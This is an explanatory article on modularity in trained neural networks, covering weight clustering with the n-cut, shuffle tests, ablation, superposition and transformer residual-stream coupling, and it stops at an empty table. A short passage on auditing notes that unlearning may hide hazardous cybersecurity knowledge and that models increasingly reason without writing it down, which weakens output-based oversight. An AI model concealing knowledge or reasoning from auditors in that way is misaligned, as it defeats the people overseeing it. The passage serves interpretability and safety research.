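# Modularity and specialization in trained neural networks, including mixture-of-experts routing

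## What it means for a trained network to have modules

Modularity is the degree to which a trained neural network divides into parts that a person could separate and study one at a time. Engineers build most complicated machines from such parts. A mechanic, for example, can open a car's gearbox without thinking about the headlights. Engineers also choose a neural network's overall shape, but an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until the outputs are good. Any separable parts inside the finished network are ones this procedure happened to produce, so researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it has any.

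### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron is the smallest working unit of a network. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons, and training adjusts them. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

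Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers, which many researchers call MLP layers, work on one token at a time, and their hidden units are what people usually mean by a language model's "neurons". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's contribution to the stream as its activation multiplied by one fixed list of numbers, so the contribution can vary in size and sign but always lies along the same line.

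### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon made the classic case for studying a complex system part by part in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have roughly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

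In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. Simon described this with a matrix whose entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside them is below some small number ε. Any dynamic system with a matrix like that behaves in these two ways. A network's weights are also matrices, so one might therefore try to find the blocks and study them one by one.

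Simon also had a reason to expect blocks in nature. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. On this view, evolution mostly produces complex things from stable smaller ones. It is hard to see how this would apply to neural networks, because the usual training procedure adjusts all the weights together in small steps and doesn't assemble a network from finished pieces. If trained networks have modules, there is probably another explanation.

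Simon also acknowledged that hardly any of all possible matrices are nearly decomposable. He warned that complex systems without this structure might largely escape human understanding, because people would have to track too many interactions at once. He left it partly open whether the world is really organized in blocks or people just fail to notice the parts that aren't.

### Clusters, jobs and names

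In Simon's building, you can predict how the rooms will behave from where the walls are. People who call a neural network "modular" often assume that its structure predicts its behavior in a similar way, but claims about structure and claims about behavior need separate evidence.

A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with strong weights inside each group and weak weights between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition based only on the learned weights, not the data or activations, and scores a division of the network with the n-cut, which is lower when the groups are less connected to each other. Functional specialization means that a part of the network matters for some tasks or inputs and not for others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system "modular" when this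 specialization is very pronounced, so a network could be modular in one sense but not the other.

A further claim is that people can name a part's job, as in "this part handles dates". This is easily confused with the claim that the part has a job at all. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the two separately for single neurons, asking whether a neuron plays an identifiable role in the computation and whether any short description covers the inputs that activate it.

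Weights can be read directly, but finding out what a part of a network is for takes an experiment. The standard one is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network's activity and seeing what gets worse. In the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, choosing afresh each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. A neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next, so this result doesn't mean that nine tenths of the neurons could be removed permanently.

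A single ablation is not enough to show that a part is specialized for one task. If removing part A hurts task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 may simply be fragile enough that any damage would have hurt it. A double dissociation rules this out by also showing that removing part B hurts task 2 and spares task 1. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity. Removing one part at a time can still mislead when parts back each other up. If either of two parts can do a whole job alone, removing just one changes nothing, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that neither matters.

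A hypothetical network shows how one of these claims can be true without another. It issues frost and flood warnings using two identical weather stations on the same roof, each taking the same twenty readings. One station feeds a group of neurons called Left, the other feeds a group called Right, and the groups connect only at the two outputs. A clustering program would easily find Left and Right.

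Now suppose Left and Right each compute half of the score for frost and half of the score for flood. Ablating Left then makes both warnings worse by the same amount. The network still has two clusters, but neither specializes in one of the warnings.

Training might instead have produced a network in which Left handles both warnings on some days and Right handles both on the rest. Ablating Left would then ruin the forecasts only on Left's days, and ablating Right would ruin them only on Right's days. This double dissociation would show that the two parts are specialized. But if the days were divided by a complicated formula in all twenty readings, one that matched no season or type of weather that meteorologists have a word for, nobody could name what each part specializes in. All the claims would be true together only if Left handled frost and Right handled flood, yet the clustering program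 would have found the same two groups of neurons in every case.

Trained networks can also have clusters without much division of labor. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and an adjustable number of connections between the halves. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves therefore needed to exchange only one bit, indicating whether a digit was odd or even, and each could have specialized completely in its own digit.

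Béna and Goodman measured structure with a common score, which for this network works out as

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

where p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that exist. Q runs from 0, when everything connects to everything, to 0.5, when the halves are cut off from each other. At Q = 0.35, which looks quite modular, they found little or no functional specialization. On two of their three measures it began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections left.

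A score of Q = 0.35 means that p is about 0.18, which leaves roughly 1,800 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message. Simon's building is no longer a good guide here. Weak coupling in the building delays influence, because a well-insulated wall lets heat through slowly, but a modest number of connections between neurons can pass on a great deal at once. Nothing in particular about training would leave those connections unused.

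A follow-up by Béna and Goodman (2025), *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used halves of 25 neurons each and added an ablation test. Specialization was still weak at Q above 0.4. It grew when the two digits varied independently, and when neurons or cross-connections were scarce. When both halves could see both digits, size mattered most, and the halves specialized if one alone was too small to recognize both digits. These are toy networks, and larger ones may behave differently, but they show that clusters in the weights don't necessarily do different work.

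### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers study groups of neurons because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things (a monosemantic neuron responds to one). Early interpretability researchers started with single neurons, which look like ready-made parts, and found that some were polysemantic. A standard example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) gave such neurons as the reason the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

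The leading explanation has been superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out in small artificial networks. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. (A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this is a cat".)

For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features as directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −½, so discarding negative readings gives exactly the right answer. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads as ½ instead. The scheme therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together, but a neuron no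 longer stands for any one feature, and the first neuron here responds to all three.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, though, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, and neither rules out modules. In the weather network, let f be the evidence for frost and g the evidence for flood. Suppose one neuron's activation is f + g and another's is f − g. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there are two features and two neurons, so nothing is in superposition. The next layer can add the activations to get 2f or subtract them to get 2g. Ablating either neuron damages both warnings, but removing the sum and keeping the difference would disable only the frost warning. Saha and colleagues argue more generally that how features share neurons is a separate question from whether someone can disrupt one computation while sparing another.

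Researchers have recently begun to dispute how polysemantic real neurons are. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons has unrelated triggers but adds the same token, "John", both when the model has to name a certain password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it has to say who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't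 expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons.

Even if the optimists are right that individual neurons are readable, that doesn't make larger parts unnecessary. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each of the four families of ordinary models tested, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow, but the number rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Someone reading such a model one neuron at a time therefore has more to read as the model grows, however clear each neuron is.

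### What an auditor could do with modules

Filan and colleagues give the basic argument for wanting modules, which is that a person can inspect each one and then combine the findings into an understanding of the whole system. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) describes how modular software already lets engineers use "local reasoning" to analyze, change or reuse one component without breaking the rest, but notes that techniques built on local reasoning don't transfer naturally to neural networks.

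Modularity is attractive for safety because an auditor might not need to understand the whole network. If a language model knew too much about breaking into computers, and that knowledge sat in a module, the auditor could find the module, examine it, remove it and check that everything else still worked. The existing alternative is "unlearning", which trains the model further so that it stops giving the dangerous answers. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods aimed at hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

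However, the standard for treating a part as removable has to be high. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* warns that a network cut into pieces can keep its overall accuracy and still behave inconsistently near decision boundaries, where a small change to the input flips the answer. Average test scores would not show this inconsistency, and auditors often care most about unusual inputs.

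*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into parts, and towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. The change is more a judgment about urgency than evidence that decomposition fails, and that urgency makes a method for checking one part of a model at a time look more useful, if those parts exist.

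Designers build divisions into some networks. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits its feed-forward layers into parallel networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them, but the design does not determine what, if anything, each expert specializes in after training.

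## Measuring clusters in a network's weights

Most networks have no built-in divisions. In 2021 Filan and colleagues searched the weights of a range of image classifiers for clusters that training might have produced. They turned each network into a graph, split the graph into clusters with a standard algorithm, scored the split, and compared the score with those of scrambled copies of the network split the same way.

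### From a network to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a numerical strength. Filan and colleagues made every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Edges join each neuron only to those in adjacent layers. An edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons, so a weight of −0.9 counts as much as one of 0.9. The graph leaves out the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums.

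Their simplest networks are fully connected, so each neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer. With 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, the graph has 1,818 nodes and about 400,000 edges. In their convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the output of one filter across the whole image). The strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link two channels.

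### The n-cut

For a cluster of neurons X, let W(X, rest) be the total strength of the edges that leave X. Let vol(X), the volume of X, be what you get by adding up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in X. (An edge inside X counts twice, once for each end.) The n-cut of a division into k clusters is the sum

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

In a small example network, neurons a and b feed neurons c and d. The weights a–c and b–d are each 0.9, and the weights a–d and b–c are each 0.1. The weights at each neuron add up to 1, so any pair of neurons has volume 2. The natural split puts a with c and b with d. This cuts the two weak edges, which total 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. The wrong split, a with d and b with c, cuts the two strong edges, for an n-cut of 1.8/2 + 1.8/2 = 1.8. Splitting the network by layer, with a and b in one cluster and c and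 d in the other, cuts every edge and gives 2, the highest possible value for two clusters.

Without dividing by volume, the best-scoring split would often be a trivial one that separates a single neuron with hardly any connections from the rest of the network.

The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by k. If we pick a cluster at random, pick an edge end inside it with probability proportional to the edge's strength, and step along that edge, the chance of leaving the cluster is n-cut/k, as Filan and colleagues show. In the example, this chance is 10% for the natural split and 90% for the wrong one. Before training, Filan and colleagues' fully connected networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 at k = 12, so about 86% of steps left their cluster. If all edges were equally strong and neurons were assigned at random to 12 equal clusters, the figure would be about 11/12, or 92%. An untrained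 network is therefore close to having no clusters.

Raw n-cuts from different papers are not always comparable. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), for example, puts a factor of ½ in front of the sum, which would give the natural split a score of 0.1.

### Spectral clustering

Nobody can check every possible division of 1,818 neurons, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. It starts from a matrix called the normalized Laplacian,

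L = D⁻¹(D − A),

where A lists the edge strengths between all pairs of neurons and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total edge strength. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, so every neuron ends up with k coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to land near each other. A standard method called k-means then groups neurons that lie close together.

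One can do this by hand for the four-neuron network. The eigenvalues of its Laplacian are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The eigenvector for 0.2 gives +1 to a and c and −1 to b and d, which is the natural split. In this very symmetrical case, the eigenvalue also equals the n-cut. The eigenvector for 1.8 corresponds to the wrong split, and the eigenvector for 2 corresponds to the split by layer.

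For a real network, the algorithm only approximates the best split, so a better one may exist. Filan and colleagues defined a network's n-cut as the n-cut of the clusters that this algorithm returns with k = 12. A lower value means more "absolute clusterability".

### The shuffle test

A network could score well on absolute clusterability just because its weights are uneven. If it has a few strong weights and many weak ones, the algorithm can often separate it into clusters by cutting mostly weak ones, even if chance alone decided which weights are strong.

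To control for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each trained network and randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each copy. They then clustered the copies and compared their n-cuts with the original's. A network with a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies has "relative clusterability". If its n-cut is lower than all 50, the p-value is about 0.02, because another random shuffle would have the lowest n-cut of the 51 about 2% of the time.

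The four-neuron example is too small to pass the shuffle test. Its two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1 can be arranged in six ways. Two of these arrangements form two strongly linked pairs of neurons, with an n-cut of 0.2, and in the other four the best possible n-cut is about 1.05. A third of all shuffles are therefore as clusterable as the original. In a layer with 65,000 weights, such a coincidence is practically impossible.

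### Results for image classifiers

The networks in this study are small by current standards, and all classify images. The simplest datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Filan and colleagues measured each network after ordinary training and again after pruning. To prune a network, they kept training it while setting more and more of its weights to zero, until 90% were zero. They chose pruning because pressure to have few connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biology. They also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

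The table shows some of their average n-cuts converted into the chance that a step leaves its cluster. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of convolutional networks.

| Network and training | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
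| Same, with dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, no dropout | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 67.8% | 30.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks in the first four rows are all more clusterable than their shuffles, and the results on Fashion-MNIST are similar. Pruning lowers the trained networks' n-cut a lot, but it lowers the shuffles' n-cut nearly as much (on MNIST without dropout, from 10.02 to 8.88 for the trained networks and from 10.17 to 9.18 for the shuffles), so most of the improvement comes from having fewer connections. Among these networks, those trained with both pruning and dropout differ most from their shuffles.

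Dropout has a surprising effect on clusterability. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, notes that dropout might be expected to reduce it, because a neuron that can't rely on any one input should spread its weights over many.

The results for convolutional networks are much less consistent. Small ones trained on MNIST were about as clusterable as their shuffles without pruning, and less clusterable than their shuffles after it. The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles only with both dropout and pruning, and Filan and colleagues note that pruning is not standard practice. The 2020 version also tested fully connected networks on a grayscale CIFAR-10. Of ten pruned networks without dropout, one was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all 320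 of theirs.

Regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, had irregular effects. With a penalty on the squares of the weights (L2), unpruned small convolutional networks on MNIST had n-cuts of 8.05 against 10.25 for their shuffles, one of the largest gaps in the study. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1), pruned fully connected networks on the same dataset scored 10.06 while their shuffles scored 2.72. This second result is hard to interpret. The L1 penalty may leave only a few sizeable weights, which shuffling scatters into small groups that are very easy to separate, whereas a working network has to link them into paths from input to output. If so, the gap reflects a property of the shuffles more than one of the network. The same may be true of the pruned VGG networks without dropout, whose shuffles also scored very low.

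Filan and colleagues compared each of six ImageNet networks, which other researchers had trained without clusters in mind, with 100 shuffled versions of itself. Every network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its shuffled versions. This is probably their best evidence that clusterability isn't limited to toy networks.

### Why clusters appear during training

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each input is two narrow images side by side. In the "same" version, both images belong to the same class, and the correct output is that class. In the "diff" version, the classes are independent, and the correct output is the sum of the two class numbers modulo 10 (an 8 and a 5 give 3). A network trained on the "diff" version could usefully process each half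 separately and combine the results at the end.

The MNIST results matched the prediction. Pruned "diff" networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, while "same" networks averaged 8.92 against 9.04. On Fashion-MNIST the gaps were much closer, at 0.41 for "diff" networks and 0.35 for "same" networks, and the "diff" networks had the higher n-cuts. "Diff" networks were therefore more clusterable relative to their shuffles on both datasets, but in absolute terms only on MNIST. A similar experiment with convolutional networks, which put the two images in different input channels, produced weaker effects in the same direction.

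If different regions of a network specialize in different types of input, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should be more clusterable than one trained on either alone. Filan and colleagues tested this by mixing MNIST with pictures of vertical lines, where the task is to count the lines, and the result went against the idea. Without dropout, pruned networks had n-cuts of 8.88 on digits alone, 7.36 on lines alone and 7.96 on the mixture. The lines dataset is very artificial, and the researchers don't put much weight on this result.

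They also trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and became no more clusterable than before training. After pruning, their n-cut of 9.34 was practically the same as that of their shuffles (9.33). With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorized all the labels, and after pruning all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. So the training procedure doesn't create clusters automatically, and a network apparently has to learn something first.

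However, these networks, trained on noise, were about as clusterable as those trained on real digits, even though the noise contained no meaningful structure for a module to represent. A low n-cut alone therefore doesn't show that a network has divided its task into sensible parts.

### Significance and size

The shuffle test can detect a difference that is reliable but small. ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks, has an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles average 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The gap is about 60 standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But 34.4% of random steps leave their cluster in the trained network, compared with 34.9% in the shuffles. For practical purposes, ResNet-50's clusters are no easier to study separately than those of a shuffled network.

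| ImageNet network | Trained | Shuffled | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% | 5.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% | 0.3 |

A large network has so many weights that randomly shuffling them gives nearly the same clustering measurement each time. The spread among the shuffled networks can become so small that even a slight difference from their average is statistically significant.

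The table also shows that a low absolute n-cut doesn't necessarily mean training made a network modular. Inception-V3 looks by far the most modular, with only a quarter of steps leaving their cluster, but its shuffled versions score almost as well, so training added very little. Filan and colleagues think the low n-cut comes from the parallel branches in its architecture.

Even in the most favorable fully connected case, with pruning and dropout, about 70% of steps leave their cluster, so a cluster isn't much like a distinct part of a machine. The 2020 version describes its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". I think that is still the fairest short description, though the networks are also more clusterable than chance.

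### The share of weight inside clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler score. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k clusters and compute

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

C is 1 if no weight crosses between clusters. For the natural split of the four-neuron network, the two strong weights contribute 0.81 each and the two weak ones 0.01 each, so C = 1.62/1.64 ≈ 0.988. Without the squaring, the share would be 0.9, so C makes the same network look more cleanly divided than the n-cut does. The main reason for using C was that a training procedure can optimize it directly, which the section "Training ordinary networks to form modules" covers.

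They adapted the spectral method of Filan and colleagues to find clusters in a single weight matrix. On a small network trained normally on CIFAR-10, they got C ≈ 0.6 with two clusters. Chance is 0.5, so the clusters are only weakly separated, and 40% of the squared weight connects one cluster to the other. The scores for Pythia-70m, a small open language model, were as follows.

| Clusters | C | Chance (1/k) |
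|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

With more than two clusters, the algorithm did no better than a random division of the neurons. Golechha and colleagues describe the clusters in normally trained networks as "highly enmeshed".

This finding is compatible with that of Filan and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Filan and colleagues measured whether networks differ from their shuffles, while the other group measured how much of the weight stays inside clusters. A small, reliable difference from the shuffles would produce both results. The comparison with 1/k is also cruder than the shuffle test, because 1/k is the chance level only if the clusters are equal in size. If one of two clusters took 72% of the neurons on each side of the matrix, a random split would also be expected to score 0.6.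 The score could also understate the clustering, because the algorithm doesn't maximize C and a better division might exist.

### Newman's modularity

Network scientists more often use a score called Q, associated with the physicist Mark Newman. Q is the share of edge strength that lies inside clusters, minus the share you would expect if the edges were rewired at random while every node kept its total strength. In the four-neuron network, the natural split keeps 90% of the strength inside clusters. Each cluster has half the total volume, so the expected share is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and Q = 0.4. The wrong split has Q = −0.4. Béna and Goodman's score, mentioned earlier, is Q for two equal halves.

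Q includes a comparison with chance, and algorithms that maximize it can choose the number of clusters themselves. But *Modularity maximization considered harmful* explains that these algorithms systematically overfit, finding communities in noise. They can also miss real communities, because in a connected network with E edges they can't find more than √(2E). In one artificial network with 30 communities, they found 18.

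A value of Q is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the groups were chosen. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports Q of about −0.005 for the recurrent weights of networks trained without any pressure towards modules. But the two groups of neurons were fixed in advance, and nothing in ordinary training pushed the weights to match them. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which proposes an alternative architecture for language models, reports that a weight graph with positive modularity appears during training. Positive modularity is weak evidence of modules, since maximizing Q on a random graph usually gives a positive value too.

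### Empty clusters and the choice of k

The n-cut counts every cluster equally, no matter how small. Suppose eleven of the twelve clusters are tiny and have no connections to the rest of the network. Those eleven and the giant twelfth cluster each contribute 0, so the n-cut is 0 and the network looks perfectly modular, even though nearly all of its neurons are in one undivided cluster.

Filan and colleagues ran into this with L2 regularization, which occasionally produced n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. This was sensible, but the published L2 averages therefore describe only networks that passed a manual check. When using the n-cut, it helps to check cluster sizes too.

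The results also depend on k, the number of clusters. *Identification of Natural Modularity* objects that the n-cut needs a notion of scale, which a definition of modularity ideally wouldn't. Filan and colleagues repeated their tests on pruned, fully connected networks using 2, 4, 7 and 10 clusters. The results for 4, 7 and 10 agreed with those for 12, but with 2 clusters none of the 40 networks was significantly clusterable. On MNIST without dropout, the average n-cut with 2 clusters was 0.333, compared with 0.330 for the shuffled networks.

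The networks' depth probably explains the exception. They have five weight matrices in a row. If all five have the same total strength w, then cutting the network halfway along its depth severs only one of them, and each side has a volume of 5w. The n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4, which is low and close to the measured values. Any network with that many layers allows such a cut, whatever it has learned, and shuffling doesn't remove it. So when k = 2, the algorithm may just be separating early layers from late ones.

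We can use the eigenvalues to choose k instead of guessing it. A graph with four clean clusters has four eigenvalues near 0 and then a jump. The four-neuron network has two small eigenvalues, 0 and 0.2, and then a jump to 1.8. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) chooses the number of clusters by finding the largest gap. In its networks, modular weights appeared only after a special regularization term was added. If a network has no clean clusters, there may be no clear gap, and the choice of k is then somewhat arbitrary.

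### What the weights leave out

Two networks can compute the same function and have different weight graphs. Many neurons apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. If you double all the weights and the bias going into such a neuron and halve all the weights coming out, the network's outputs stay the same. But this quadruples the ratio of the neuron's incoming weights to its outgoing weights, which can change the n-cut. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have low n-cuts, they rescaled every neuron to a fixed standard after each step, because training could otherwise have lowered the n-cut without making the network "any more modular in any real sense".

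The graph also doesn't show what happens when the network runs. A neuron with a very negative bias might never fire, but its strong connections would still hold a cluster together. Two strong paths with opposite signs might cancel out, but the graph would still show two strong links. The score doesn't depend on the network's inputs either, even though a connection that matters a lot for photographs of dogs might carry no signal for photographs of trucks.

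An alternative is to group neurons by how they behave. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* distinguishes an "upstream" version, which groups neurons that respond similarly to changes in the input, from a "downstream" version, which groups neurons whose changes have similar effects on the output. However, similar behavior doesn't show that neurons exchange signals, since two neurons can respond alike because both depend on the same pixels.

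### The residual stream in a transformer

In the image classifiers, a weight usually links one neuron directly to another. In a transformer, neurons and attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) write to the residual stream, and later ones read from it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compares the stream to a shared radio band. Any component can in principle pass information to any later one, even many layers away, but no single weight connects them.

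If the graph has a node for each number in the stream and connects components to the numbers they write or read, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose the stream has two numbers, writer 1 and reader 1 both use the direction (1, 0), and writer 2 and reader 2 both use (0, 1). The graph then has two separate clusters and an n-cut of 0.

If everything is rotated by 45 degrees, writer 1 and reader 1 both use (0.71, 0.71), and writer 2 and reader 2 both use (−0.71, 0.71). Each reader still receives what it did before, because the other writer's contributions through the two numbers cancel. But the graph uses absolute values, so every component connects to both numbers with strength 0.71. The best split into two clusters has an n-cut of 1, which means that half of all steps leave their cluster. The graph therefore no longer shows the clusters, although the two channels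 are still separate.

This weakens the evidence from Pythia-70m. In their language models, Golechha and colleagues worked with the input and output matrices of feed-forward layers, which have the coordinates of the residual stream on one side. A low C rules out clusters aligned with those coordinates, but there could still be clusters aligned with other directions.

Wang avoids the problem by multiplying the writing and reading matrices together before measuring anything. If W is the matrix with which one component writes and R the matrix with which a later one reads, the score is

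coupling = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the two-number example, the coupling is 1 between each writer and its own reader and 0 between the others, both before and after the rotation. For a stream of d numbers, the squared coupling averages exactly 1/d if the directions are random, which gives a baseline for every pair.

Wang applied this to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. One head can affect another in three ways, which makes 28,512 possible links, and 1,051 of them were unusually strong for their type and distance. A standard community-detection algorithm divided the resulting graph into five communities. Each spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so none resembled a single layer.

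*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) looks for clusters in activations instead. The study ran models on 1,000 samples of text, linked numbers in the residual stream that rose and fell together or in opposition, and found between 6 and 87 communities at each depth. The number of communities depends on the layer, the model and the algorithm's settings.

In Wang's graph, one community of 30 heads contained all five of GPT-2's known "induction heads", which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Wang found that community using only the weights. Switching it off destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences, so at least one cluster in a transformer's weights seems to have a specific function.

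## Testing whether groups of neurons do separate jobs

Switching off Wang's community of 30 attention heads destroyed GPT-2's ability to copy, but showing that those heads specialize in copying would take further controls, such as switching off a different 30 heads. Controls like these are easiest to run on small networks and image classifiers, because researchers can train many copies and damage each one in many ways.

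### Importance and coherence

Hod, Filan and colleagues ran such controls on image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (first titled *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*). They used spectral clustering to divide each network into 16 clusters of neurons, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, and then split each cluster by layer. For each resulting group, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group's importance is how far test accuracy falls when all the weights into and out of its neurons are set to zero.

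"Coherence" is meant to capture whether a group's neurons work on the same thing. One measure is the range of accuracy losses across classes when the group is removed. If accuracy falls by 30 points on cats, 2 points on trucks and something in between on every other class, the range is 28 points. Another measure uses an optimizer to build an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly excite all the neurons at once, they probably respond to related features.

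To combine the results for a network, Hod and colleagues ranked each group against its 19 random groups and computed

F = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

where p is a group's position in its ranking, from 0.025 if it beats all 19 random groups to 0.975 if it loses to all of them. Chance gives F = 0.98. A group in first place adds 3.69 to the sum and a group in last place only 0.03, so a few winners can outweigh many losers. If three groups in ten came first and the other seven came last, F would still be 1.12.

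They therefore also reported an average effect, the mean of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a group's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and a group with a value of 1.2 is 1.5 times as important as its random groups. The table shows results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. Dashes mark tests they did not report.

| Network | Importance, F | Importance, average effect | Spread across classes, F | Best-image score, F |
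|---|---|---|---|---|
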